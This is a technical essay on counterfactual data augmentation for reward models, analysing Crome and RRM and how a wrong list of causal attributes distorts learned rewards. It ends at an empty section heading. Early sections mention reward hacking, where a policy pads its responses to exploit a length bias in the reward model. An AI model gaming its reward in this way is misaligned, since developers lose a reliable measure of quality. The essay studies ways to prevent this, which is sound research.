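# Counterfactual augmentation for reward models when the causal attributes are wrong

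## How counterfactual augmentation works, and how its attribute list can be wrong

Counterfactual augmentation makes extra training data for a reward model, which scores an AI system's responses so that developers can train the system on the scores. The designer has a language model rewrite an existing response to change one chosen property and keep the others the same, then adds both versions to the training data with a label for which should score higher. The aim is for the score to depend on properties that make a response good, such as accuracy, and not on those that merely tend to accompany good responses, such as length. The method needs a list of the properties that count, and the people or language models that write it can get it wrong.

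### Reward models and spurious cues

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a query and two responses and picks the better one. They train a reward model on many such choices to give any single response a numerical score. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly, or they sample several responses and keep the one with the top score (best-of-N selection).

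The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to query $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

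Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ summed over all pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. (Some reward models take both responses at once and output the probability directly. The methods below work for either kind.)

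This objective doesn't take into account why the winning response was preferred. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) gives a simple example. If the longer response wins in 80% of the pairs, a model that only counts tokens (the word fragments that language models process) gets 80% of the choices right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting version of that model scores the longer response about 1.39 higher, whatever the two responses contain, because $\sigma(1.39)\approx 0.8$. In the roughly 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues trained on, the longer response won about 60% of the time. Length is a weaker cue in that data, but a reward model can still learn to use it, and a policy trained on the resulting score can then increase its reward by padding its responses, which researchers call reward hacking.

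Newer reward models still have this problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, name length and an overly agreeable tone as cues that reward models overfit to. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with one good response and one that exploits a known weakness. It reports that eight reward models failed severely on some of the benchmark's 13 kinds of exploit.

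### What makes an attribute causal

An attribute is any property of a response that can vary. It is causal if it makes the response better for the given query, and spurious if it correlates with being preferred in the data but doesn't improve quality.

Liu and colleagues prove that comparison data can't always show which attributes cause a rater's choice. Suppose the choice depends on a quality signal $s$ and an artifact $a$ through $\sigma(\beta_s s + \beta_a a + \alpha)$, and that $a = ks + m$ for some positive $k$. Then a model in which the artifact has no effect ($\beta_a = 0$) and one in which it does ($\beta_a = 1$) predict the same choices, once $\beta_s$ drops by $k$ and the constant shifts to match. More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the correlation is weaker, the two models can be told apart in principle, but this is often hard in practice. This is the best argument for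 counterfactual edits, since an edit that changes one attribute and not the other breaks the correlation.

Length may really influence raters. If it does, it is a cause of their choices, and a perfect experiment on the raters would confirm it. Liu and colleagues allow for this: their causal diagram may contain an arrow from the artifact to the preference label, and they still want a reward model that ignores the artifact. "Spurious" therefore includes some attributes that do influence raters but that the designer thinks should not. No edit can settle which of a rater's reasons deserve weight, so the designer has to judge. That judgment is probably safe for emojis, but for other attributes it needs a defense.

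*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which the causal attribute is known. A hidden engagement variable drives both content quality $C$ and response length, and preference is $Y = 2C + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. An estimator that partials out length finds a weight near zero for it, which is correct because the simulation gives length no effect. In real preference data, the true effect of length is unknown. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also assumes a split between causal and spurious factors, and its example of a spurious factor is response length on mathematical tasks. Most people would accept that example, since extra words do not make a solution more correct.

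A medical question is less easy, and it will serve as the running example. Someone writes: "I have had a sharp pain low on the right side of my belly since this morning. What is it?" Consider three attributes of a response: its accuracy, how openly it states its uncertainty (a written description cannot settle whether this is appendicitis), and its length. For the sake of argument, let the true reward be

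$$R^* = 2\times\text{accuracy} + 1\times\text{stated uncertainty} + 0\times\text{length}.$$

The numbers are invented. If careful answers in the training data also tend to be longer, length will correlate with being preferred, and an ordinary reward model will probably give it a positive weight. Length is spurious here only by assumption, since a reader who is in pain and using a phone might prefer shorter answers.

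### Crome: building the pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, turned the idea into a full training pipeline called Crome, short for Causally Robust Reward Modeling. Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of roughly 60,000 preference pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) revised the paper under the same title for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

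The first stage produces the attribute list. For each query, an oracle model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main runs) is given the query and both responses and asked to return five "mutually exclusive" attributes, with importance scores that sum to one. "Oracle" is the paper's name for this role and does not imply that the model is right. For each attribute, the same model then lists five concrete elements that raise or lower it. In one worked example, the query asked for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the oracle returned accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

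The oracle model edits both responses one attribute at a time, upgrading the one that lost the original comparison and degrading the one that won. To degrade accuracy in the global-warming answer, it changed the explanation of greenhouse gases to say that they "make the sky brighter". The original and edited versions form a causal pair, labeled so that the version with more of the attribute wins. A separate verification prompt then returns Pass or Fail, depending on whether the edit substantially changed its target attribute and left the rest alone. In this example, nine of the ten edits passed, and the upgrade to conciseness failed.

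Causal pairs alone may not separate clarity from length, because a rewrite that adds clarity may also add words. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs. It takes two responses written for one query, attaches them to an unrelated query, and labels them a tie. In the paper's example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a play by John Fletcher, are attached to a question about the difference between the RS232 and RS485 data standards, which neither answers. Differences between the two responses, such as length or phrasing, should then not affect the score. The method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious attributes, which Srivastava and colleagues present as one of its main advantages.

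At this point the data are about 21 times their original size, and a filter cuts them to about 3.5 times. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original comparisons, predicts the outcome of each new pair, and the filter keeps the pair only if the prediction differs from the label by more than 0.2. This is meant to focus training on informative examples. Suppose the oracle lists length as a virtue of medical answers, but the original comparisons favor shorter ones. If the baseline gives the lengthened version a 30% chance of winning and the label is 100%, the pair stays. If the baseline gave it 85%, the filter would drop the pair. The filter thus concentrates training on pairs where the list conflicts with the original data, whether the list corrects the data, as Crome intends, or introduces a mistake.

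### The two-part loss

Crome trains on the original pairs, the causal pairs and the neutral pairs together. With $\Delta_{wl}$ for the score gap between winner and loser and $\Delta_{12}$ for the gap between two tied responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{original, causal}} \log\sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{neutral}} -\tfrac12\Big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{12})+\log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\Big].$$

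The first sum is ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and it rewards a wide gap in the labelled direction. The second is smallest when the two tied scores are equal. It costs about 0.69 per pair at a gap of 0 and 1.13 at a gap of 2, whichever response is ahead. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. (Both versions of the paper print the second sum with an extra minus sign, which would push tied responses apart. The form here follows the stated aim of a gap near zero.)

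This loss does not use the importance scores. An edit to conciseness, which the oracle scored at 0.1, gets the same kind of label and the same weight as an edit to accuracy, which it scored at 0.3. Listing an attribute is therefore close to an all-or-nothing decision, even when the oracle gave it little importance.

### RRM: no list, one blanket assumption

Liu and colleagues had published a simpler method, RRM (robust reward model), the year before. It does not edit responses or name attributes. It shuffles the dataset twice, so that each query has its own two responses and four from other queries. These six responses make fifteen pairs. The pair made of the query's own two responses keeps the rater's label. In eight pairs, only one response was written for the query, and it is labeled better than the other. This applies even to the response the rater rejected, on the assumption that it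 is still an acceptable answer. The remaining six pairs contain only responses from other queries and are labeled as ties.

A response taken from another query can have plenty of bold type and still lose, because it is about something else. Over thousands of such pairs, bold type becomes about as common in losing responses as in winning ones, so it stops predicting the label. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the winning responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some fresh candidate responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that augmentation with responses from other queries is effective.

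RRM avoids the risk of a wrong attribute list by treating every feature that depends only on the responses, and not on the query, as an artifact. Liu and colleagues give length, formatting and stock phrases as examples. But readable prose and ordinary courtesy don't depend on the query either, and RRM has no way to make an exception for them. On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, its average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, but its accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by these artifacts. That would explain a small gain on the reasoning questions, but it doesn't obviously explain a loss.

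Crome's neutral pairs rely on much of the same assumption. Labeling two responses a tie under an unrelated query is correct only if neither is better in a way that still matters for that query. This seems reasonable for two summaries of a Fletcher play, but less so if one of the responses insults the reader.

It is also unclear whether ties reduce the reward model's biases on relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the tie labels teach the reward model that bullet points "should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant ...". Taken literally, this leaves the bonus for bullet points in place on every relevant answer, and a policy will mostly produce relevant answers. A flexible enough reward model could satisfy all the ties and keep its biases when the response is on topic. The planted-phrase experiment is some evidence that this does not fully happen, since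 its candidates were all written for the query and RRM still resisted the phrase.

### From the true attributes to the oracle's list

Crome rests on an assumption about what the true reward depends on. In symbols,

$$R^*(x,y) = f^*\big(x,\, c(y)\big),$$

where $c(y)$ stands for the causal attributes of response $y$. Given the query and these attributes, nothing else about the response carries information about its quality. Srivastava and colleagues add a stability condition. If someone repeated the whole process of writing and judging answers, "with a different labeler" for instance, the relation between causal attributes and reward would stay the same, whereas the correlations with spurious attributes might change.

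The ICLR version first assumes that the true causal attributes, $c(y)$, are known, and uses this assumption to work out which pairs to create and how to label them. It then replaces the true attributes with the oracle model's five attributes, which it describes as proxies. The description of the framework changed accordingly, from "grounded in an explicit causal model" in 2025 to "inspired by" one in 2026, and the 2026 abstract refers to rubrics that are causally relevant or that the oracle "deems to be" so.

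The substitution is reasonable in practice, and with these proxies Crome beats RRM by up to 5.3 percentage points of average accuracy on RewardBench. But the justification for the labels relies on the causal attributes $c(y)$, while the training data contain the oracle's version, $\hat{c}(y)$. Misspecification is any mismatch between $c(y)$ and $\hat{c}(y)$.

### Three ways for the list to be wrong

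An omitted attribute is one that matters but is missing from the list. Suppose the oracle's list for the abdominal-pain question includes accuracy but not stated uncertainty. Then no causal pair deliberately varies stated uncertainty. The original comparisons stay in the training set, so the reward model can still learn from any information they contain about it, but they also retain all the correlations that made augmentation seem necessary. In the neutral pairs, answers that differ in stated uncertainty are labeled as ties, at least under unrelated queries.

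Srivastava and colleagues print a pair of medical answers that can be judged differently depending on which attributes are on the list. The query asks for help, in the role of a doctor, with diagnosing intense abdominal discomfort. The preferred response is longer and suggests gastroparesis. The rejected response suggests gastroenteritis, lists food poisoning, gastritis and appendicitis as other possibilities, and leaves the diagnosis to blood tests and imaging. The paper presents the pair as a case of politeness bias because the rejected response opens with "Sure, I can help you with that." But the preferred one opens with "Certainly!", so the two hardly differ in politeness. The recorded preference looks right if the list includes level of detail, but it is at least debatable if the list includes stated uncertainty, even though the preferred response also notes near the end that other causes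 are possible.

A falsely included attribute is a spurious one that appears on the list. If length is listed for the abdominal-pain question, the pipeline writes longer versions of the same answer and labels them as preferred. This is a different and worse problem than leaving a spurious cue alone, because the training data now contain examples that serve only to strengthen it. Few oracle models would probably list "length" itself. They are more likely to list completeness or detail, which overlap with length and are often real merits of an answer.

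The global-warming example shows how hard it can be to separate causal attributes from spurious ones. Its list of causal attributes includes format and conciseness, yet Srivastava and colleagues call formatting and length spurious elsewhere in the same paper. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the user asked for a table and causal attributes depend on the query. The elements listed under each attribute are harder to justify. Under format, the oracle listed a short introductory sentence that acknowledges the question, and the edit that upgraded format added such a sentence to the losing response. Liu and colleagues planted a similar opening as an artificial cue. Under conciseness, the oracle listed "omission of essential details or context" as a way to increase it. Omitting essential details may make an answer more concise, but an answer that does so should not win a comparison.

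The fixed number of attributes makes both errors likely. The oracle must return five for every query, so it has to omit two if seven matter, and add three that don't matter if only two do, as in the invented formula above. For the question of which layer of the OSI networking model TCP runs at, which has a one-word answer, it listed correctness, conciseness, completeness, clarity and context.

The third kind of error involves a contested attribute, one whose value, or direction of value, differs between people or contexts. It can occur even when the oracle has not overlooked or invented anything. For example, one person with abdominal pain wants every possibility spelled out, while another wants a plain instruction to go to hospital and finds the caveats frightening. Let $R^*_g$ be the true reward according to group $g$. If stated uncertainty has a positive weight in one group's $R^*_g$ and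 a negative weight in another's, no single $f^*$ describes both groups. A causal pair still needs a winner, so whoever lists stated uncertainty with the label that more of it is better has taken one group's side.

Context can also determine whether more of an attribute makes a response better or worse. Admitting some doubt improves a flatly confident diagnosis, but adding a sixth disclaimer to a cautious one makes it harder to use. Crome's labels can't reflect this difference because Crome always labels the upgraded response as better.

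The stability condition assumes that a different labeler would relate attributes to reward in the same way, which excludes contested attributes. Some of the paper's own failure cases are hard to reconcile with this assumption. In one, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The benchmark's preferred response declines and recommends a lawyer, while Crome, RRM and the ordinary reward model all choose the response that drafts the notice. Many users would make the same choice. Srivastava and colleagues count the case as a failure but also call it "a subjective boundary case".

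### Errors in the list and errors in the edits

Even with a perfect attribute list, the language model can make errors when it carries out the edits. Asked to make the abdominal-pain answer more accurate, it might also make the answer longer or drop the sentence expressing doubt. Srivastava and colleagues expect some of these off-target changes, so they draw many of their neutral pairs from edited responses.

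A better editor, or a stricter check on its work, reduces off-target changes but does not fix a wrong attribute list. Crome's verification prompt receives the attribute from the list and tests whether the edit changed that attribute and left the others alone. It does not test whether the answer got better or worse. An edit that lengthens a medical answer while keeping every fact and caveat intact should therefore pass, even if length should never have been on the list.

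The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart in the finished training set. Suppose the winner of a pair is longer than the loser. Length may have been on the attribute list, or accuracy may have been on the list and the rewrite meant to change it also changed the length. Both errors teach the reward model to favor longer responses in much the same way, so finding the cause requires checking the list and the edits separately.

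## Theory: what a wrong list does to the learned reward

We assume for now that every edit changes only the listed attribute, so any harm comes from the list. The closest thing to a theorem about this harm is in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), which predates Crome and concerns text classifiers. It studies a method in which people make a small edit to a training example to flip its correct label, and a classifier then trains on both versions.

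Their opening example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. If an annotator changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, it contradicts the first. A simple classifier trained only on these two examples puts all its weight on the verb, because every other word appears once with each label. It would then miss a contradiction made by changing "two" to "three", which a classifier trained on ordinary data might have caught.

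### A linear model with one feature left unedited

Joshi and He turn this into a small model that they can solve exactly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Robust features $x_r$ have the same relation to the label in training and in later use, while the relation between spurious features $x_s$ and the label can change. Both are normally distributed around means that flip sign with the label:

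$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I).$$

The classifier computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$, with weights chosen by least squares on unlimited data. If the variances and the lengths of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are all 1, the fitted weights without any edits are $\hat w = \tfrac13[\mu_r, \mu_s]$. Both kinds of feature get the same factor of one third because they play the same role in the training data. The desired weights, $w_{\text{inv}} = [\tfrac12\mu_r, 0]$, are zero on the spurious features.

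An edit moves $x$ and flips its label. The best edit to the robust features shifts them by $-2y\mu_r$, which takes a typical example of one class to the typical position of the other. The spurious features don't change, but they now appear with the opposite label. With one edited copy for each original, every value of $x_s$ occurs equally often with each label, so the correlation vanishes and least squares returns exactly $w_{\text{inv}}$, without anyone having to identify the spurious features. This is the theoretical case for augmentation, and it holds fully within the model.

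Now split the robust features into $x_{r1}$, which the editors change, and $x_{r2}$, which they leave alone. The second group goes through exactly what the spurious features went through: it stays put while the label flips. Writing $a$ for $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$, the fitted weights become

$$\hat w_{\text{inc}} = \Big[\tfrac{1}{1+a}\,\mu_{r1},\ 0,\ 0\Big].$$

The unedited robust feature gets a weight of zero, although it predicts the label as reliably as before. The classifier can no longer distinguish it from a spurious feature.

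The factor is exactly zero only when there are as many edits as originals. With one edited copy for every three originals, and $a = \tfrac12$, the factor on both $x_{r2}$ and $x_s$ falls from 0.33 to 0.14. So a designer who worries about omissions can use fewer edits, but this weakens the protection against spurious features by the same proportion.

### The threshold in Proposition 1

Partial editing has a cost (it discards $x_{r2}$) and a benefit (it discards $x_s$). To compare them, Joshi and He measure how far a classifier's outputs are from those of the robust one:

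$$\ell(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal F}\big[(w_{\text{inv}}^\top x - w^\top x)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal F$ is a test distribution in which the spurious features no longer carry any information about the label. Their Proposition 1 states that partial editing does worse than no augmentation if

$$a < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

Because $\|\mu_r\|^2 = 1$, $a$ can be read as the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. Based on the published figure, using edits that cover less than about three quarters of that signal is worse than using no edits.

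The proof in their appendix contains a slip that changes this number. The error without augmentation is $\tfrac16$, which is correct. For partial edits, the appendix arrives at $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{1+a} - a$. The last term depends on how the edited features vary with the robust features as a whole, and the calculation treats the edited and unedited ones as uncorrelated. They are not, since both have means that flip with the label. The appendix's own formula for the covariance of $x_r$, a few lines earlier, includes this correlation. With it restored, the last term becomes $\tfrac{2a}{1+a}$, and

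$$\ell(\hat w_{\text{inc}}) = \frac12 + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

This equals $\tfrac16$ at $a = 0.5$. For $a$ between 0.5 and 0.767, augmentation increases the error under the published formula but reduces it under the corrected one. At $a = 0.6$, for example, the error without augmentation is 0.167. With augmentation, it is 0.275 under the published formula and 0.125 under the corrected one.

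Measuring error by the share of wrong classifications instead of squared distance gives the same threshold. On the test distribution, the classifier trained without augmentation is right 76% of the time. The classifier trained on partially edited data is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is also 76% at $a = 0.5$, and rises to 78% at $a = 0.6$. So 0.5 is very probably the right figure for the model as Joshi and He define it.

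Their qualitative conclusion survives, since editing only a small part of what matters can still be worse than editing nothing. (They also report experiments on real text in which classifiers often did badly on kinds of edit absent from their training data.) But neither constant should be carried over to other settings, because both depend on the choice to make the spurious signal as strong as the robust one. If its squared length is $s$ instead of 1, the corrected break-even point is

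$$a = \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

Edits need to cover only a quarter of the robust signal to break even when the spurious cue is strong ($s = 3$), but 80% of it when the cue is weak ($s = 0.25$). Training with an incomplete list removes the spurious cue but also loses some of the robust signal, so whether it helps depends on how strong the cue was.

### From classifiers to preference pairs

If Crome's oracle lists accuracy and omits stated uncertainty, this result does not quite imply that the weight on stated uncertainty goes to zero. In Joshi and He's model, the original and the edited copy are separate training examples, so an unedited feature appears under both labels. A reward model instead learns from the difference between the two versions' scores. If the score is a weighted sum of attributes, any attribute that the edit leaves alone cancels. The loss on a clean causal pair that differs by one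 unit of accuracy is then $-\log\sigma(w_{\text{acc}})$, which does not include the weight on stated uncertainty.

Causal pairs can still affect an omitted attribute indirectly. Suppose accuracy and stated uncertainty always rise together in the original comparisons, by one unit each, and the answer with more of both wins 80% of the time. These comparisons fix only the sum of the two weights, at 1.39. Crome labels every accuracy edit as a win for the more accurate version, so the weight on accuracy keeps growing until training stops. If it stops at 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% chance of winning, and the sum still fits the original data, the weight on stated uncertainty is $-0.81$. The reward model then penalizes stated uncertainty, although no label penalized it on its own.

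Ties act on an omitted attribute directly. A worked example, which does not come from the literature, gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let every pair differ by one unit of one attribute, and let $w$ be the weight on it. There are $n$ original pairs, in which the version with more of the attribute wins a share $p$ of the time, and $m$ ties. The tie loss treats each tie as half a win and half a loss, so the best-fitting weight satisfies

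$$\sigma(w) = \frac{np + m/2}{n+m}.$$

At $p = 0.8$ and without ties, the weight is 1.39. With as many ties as original pairs, the fitted win rate drops to 65% and the weight to 0.62. With three times as many ties as original pairs, they drop to 57.5% and 0.30. RRM builds six ties for each original pair, which would give a weight of 0.17. The weight never reaches zero, so an omitted attribute fares somewhat better here than in the classifier.

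A worthless attribute that is falsely included starts with $p = 0.5$ and a weight of 0. Adding $n$ causal pairs labeled "more is better" raises its fitted win rate to 75% and its weight to 1.10. The same arithmetic applies to a contested attribute on which the original raters split evenly. Their choices cancel out, so the list gives the attribute a weight of 1.10 in whichever direction it specifies.

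Ties can change how the reward model ranks responses because they lower the weights of unlisted attributes, while causal pairs maintain the weights of listed ones. If ties shrank every weight by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. In the abdominal-pain example, the invented true reward is 2 for accuracy, 1 for stated uncertainty and 0 for length. The original comparisons reflect these values, except that the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Each attribute gets equal numbers of original pairs and ties, and each listed attribute also gets the same number of causal pairs. The correct list contains accuracy and stated uncertainty, and the wrong one contains accuracy and length.

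| Attribute | True weight | Original pairs only | Correct list | Wrong list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Stated uncertainty | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| Length | 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

With the correct list, augmentation halves the weight on length, as intended, but it also produces a wrong trade-off between accuracy and stated uncertainty. Accuracy was weighted twice as heavily as stated uncertainty and is now weighted only about 1.3 times as heavily, because an edit to either gets the same label.

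The wrong list doubles the weight on length and halves the weight on stated uncertainty. Replacing one unit of stated uncertainty with one unit of length now raises the learned reward by 0.38, although it lowers the true reward by 1. With only the original comparisons, the same change would have lowered the learned reward by 0.59. So in this example, the designer would have done better not to augment.

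Real reward models do not have one weight per attribute, and real pairs differ in many ways at once, so the table is only a guide to the direction of the errors. Their size in practice has to be measured.

### Ties and qualities that matter for every query

The arithmetic above supposes that a tie under one query affects the score under another. As noted earlier, a flexible reward model can avoid this by valuing an attribute only when the answer is on topic. In the simplest version,

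$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\sum_j w_j\,a_j(y),$$

where $a_j(y)$ is the amount of attribute $j$ in the response, and $g$ is 1 if the response addresses the query and 0 otherwise. Every response to an unrelated query then scores 0, so this model satisfies all the ties whatever its weights are. With such a gate, it would also keep its full preference for civil answers, which ties between a courteous and an insulting answer might otherwise erode.

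Crome's data push the reward model towards a gated score. Many of its ties reuse a causal pair under an unrelated query, so the more accurate answer is labelled better under the original query and tied under the unrelated one. A score must depend on the query to fit both labels, as a gated score does.

But a gate would protect a bias towards length just as well. The ties don't distinguish length from civility. They can reduce the length bias in relevant answers only if their effect spills over from irrelevant ones, and the same spillover can weaken the reward for civility. Only the causal pairs or the original comparisons can separate the two attributes, and the causal pairs depend on the list.

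Civility is unlikely to be on the list. Crome prompts the oracle for attributes that "should largely depend on the Question". This steers it away from general virtues, but only weakly, since accuracy and clarity appear on many lists. Srivastava and colleagues also class politeness as spurious. This is easy to accept for stock opening phrases, but harder for the difference between a respectful and a contemptuous answer to a frightened patient.

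Some evidence on how much the ties matter comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained one version of Crome on causal pairs alone and another with ties under unrelated queries added. On RewardBench's safety questions, the version without ties beat RRM by 13.5 percentage points and the version with them by 13.2. The ties did no visible damage there, but this is a weak test of the worry about civility, because whether a refusal is right depends heavily on the query.

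On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the version without ties scored 7.0 points below RRM and the version with ties scored 0.7 above. The responses to these questions are on topic, so the ties must have had some effect on how the model scores on-topic responses. reWordBench alters RewardBench's items in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or extra punctuation. The ties are supposed to make the model insensitive to such changes, yet the gain over RRM fell from 9.2 to 8.1 points when they were added. (Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of tie improved on causal pairs alone, which does not match these figures.) The results on both benchmarks are consistent with a partial gate, but also with other explanations.

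Srivastava and colleagues also tried a kind of tie that the reward model cannot satisfy by using a gate. A language model rewrites the losing answer until it matches the winner on the listed attributes, and the two then count as a tie under the original query. This gave the largest gain on reWordBench, 12.5 points, but it also depends much more on the list. If stated uncertainty is missing from the list, the rewrite leaves that difference in place, and the tie label then treats it as having no value on the query where it matters. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the rewrites match the causal content imperfectly, but an incomplete list would be a problem even if the rewrites were perfect.

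### What the confidence filter keeps

Crome's filter keeps a pair only if the baseline reward model's prediction is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 0.5 for a tie. The filter therefore drops a causal pair if the baseline scores the labeled winner at least 1.39 above the other response, and it keeps a tie only if the baseline's scores for the two responses differ by more than 0.85.

The filter removes pairs when the baseline is confident in their labels, so the pairs it keeps may be more likely to have wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 causal pairs have the wrong label, and the filter removes half of the correct pairs but only a tenth of the wrong ones. It then keeps 450 correct pairs and 90 wrong ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to about 17%. The share rises whenever the baseline is better than chance at telling right labels from wrong ones. The baseline correctly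 predicts about 75% of held-out comparisons in UltraFeedback, so its low confidence in a label is probably some evidence that the label is wrong.

They contain less information where the baseline is itself biased, which is where Crome is meant to help. If the original comparisons strongly favor length and the oracle also lists length, the baseline agrees with the wrong labels and the filter removes many of them. Removing 60 of the 100 wrong pairs in the example would lower the share of wrong labels to about 8%. So the filter favors wrong labels when the list introduces the mistake, but not when the original data already contains it.

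The filter affects ties differently. When neither response addresses the query, the baseline can only base a strong preference on properties that carry over between queries, such as length, formatting and civility. The filter removes pairs of equally courteous answers more often, but it is likely to keep a courteous answer paired with an insulting one if the baseline has learned to reward civility. It therefore concentrates the ties on whatever properties the baseline rewards most strongly across queries, whether or not it should reward them.

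In the table's example, the filter makes the learned reward considerably worse. The original comparisons favor accuracy by 88% to 12%, so the filter removes the causal pairs for accuracy as uninformative but keeps the ties that push accuracy's weight down. For length, where the split is 60% to 40%, it keeps the causal pairs and removes the ties. With the wrong list, the weights become 0.80 for accuracy, 0.47 for stated uncertainty and 1.39 for length. Even with the correct list, filtering leaves stated uncertainty (1.07) with more weight than accuracy (0.80).

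The example exaggerates the effect, because all pairs for an attribute are identical, so the filter keeps all of them or none. A gated reward model would also be less affected by the ties. But the mechanism does not depend on these simplifications. Training Crome on the same lists with and without the filter would test the mechanism directly.

### The recovery theorem in the Crome preprint

The 2025 version of the Crome paper contained a theoretical guarantee. Srivastava and colleagues treat attributes as yes-or-no variables and assume that the true reward is a quadratic function of the causal attributes alone. The learned reward may also include terms for spurious attributes. Each edit flips one causal attribute and leaves all the others unchanged. The learner then estimates the coefficients from the differences between edited and original answers, using a lasso (a regression that limits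 the total size of the coefficients).

With $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $M$ edited examples, the error in the estimated coefficients is roughly

$$O\!\left(\|\theta_{\mathcal N^c}\|_1\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{M}}\Big)\right),$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal N^c}$ stands for the coefficients that are not among the largest ones, whose number is proportional to $k$. The attraction of this result is that $\ell$ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million makes the square-root term only about 1.4 times as large. This is a formal version of the claim that nobody has to name the spurious attributes.

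The theorem assumes that the list is correct. If a causal attribute is missing, no edit flips it, so its column in the regression is all zeros. The edited examples then provide no information about that attribute's own effect, however many there are, though they may still show how it modifies the effect of a listed attribute. A falsely included attribute breaks the argument for a different reason. The regression can recover the true reward only from values that reflect it, and flipping such an attribute would leave those values unchanged. But Crome does not observe those values. It takes its labels from the list instead, and marks one version of the answer as better even though the true reward is the same for both.

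The theorem also assumes that changing a causal attribute does not change any spurious ones, which rules out the link between clarity and length that Crome's neutral pairs are meant to handle. The ICLR version drops the theorem's section, except for a stray remark about the size of the error, and lists formal guarantees of invariance to spurious attributes as future work.

### Choosing what the score should ignore

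Behind these methods is a requirement that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, made precise. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing the irrelevant parts of its input does not change its prediction. For a reward model, let $y(z)$ be the response as it would have been if some attribute $Z$ had taken the value $z$. Invariance to $Z$ then means that

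$$r(x, y(z)) = r(x, y(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Someone has to choose $Z$ before the definition can be applied. A reward model can be invariant to length or to stated uncertainty, and the definition gives no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other. The developer's choice also matters in what Veitch and colleagues call a stress test, in which a developer perturbs supposedly irrelevant parts of the input and checks whether the output changes. The wrong list in the table moves the reward model closer to invariance to stated uncertainty, and this would count as an improvement in a stress test if the developer treated stated uncertainty as irrelevant.

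Knowing $Z$ isn't enough either. Veitch and colleagues find that the training penalty needed for invariance, and the guarantees it gives about performance on new kinds of data, depend on the data's true causal structure, in particular on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. In Joshi and He's linear model, the label generates the features, whereas in preference data a rater reads the responses and then produces the label. This is another reason to recheck results about classifiers before applying them to reward models.

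Preference data alone cannot determine the choice of $Z$. In the linear model, the robust and spurious features got the same factor of one third even with unlimited data. That result is about classifiers, but the proof by Liu and colleagues described earlier leads to the same conclusion for comparisons when an artifact and a quality signal always vary together. Edited responses can separate the two, provided that someone then asks raters which version they prefer. Crome assigns the label without asking raters, so its causal pairs add the list's assumption about an attribute but no new evidence about what raters think.

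Asking the raters would still not show which of their reasons deserve weight. Collecting comparisons from many different raters and applying Crome's stability condition would not show this either. The condition suggests treating whatever shifts between labelers as spurious, but the weight of a contested attribute also shifts between labelers. If some patients value stated uncertainty and others dislike it, it will look as unstable as a spurious attribute. A designer who relied on stability would then train the reward model to ignore something that both groups care about.

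## Controlled experiments with omitted and false attributes

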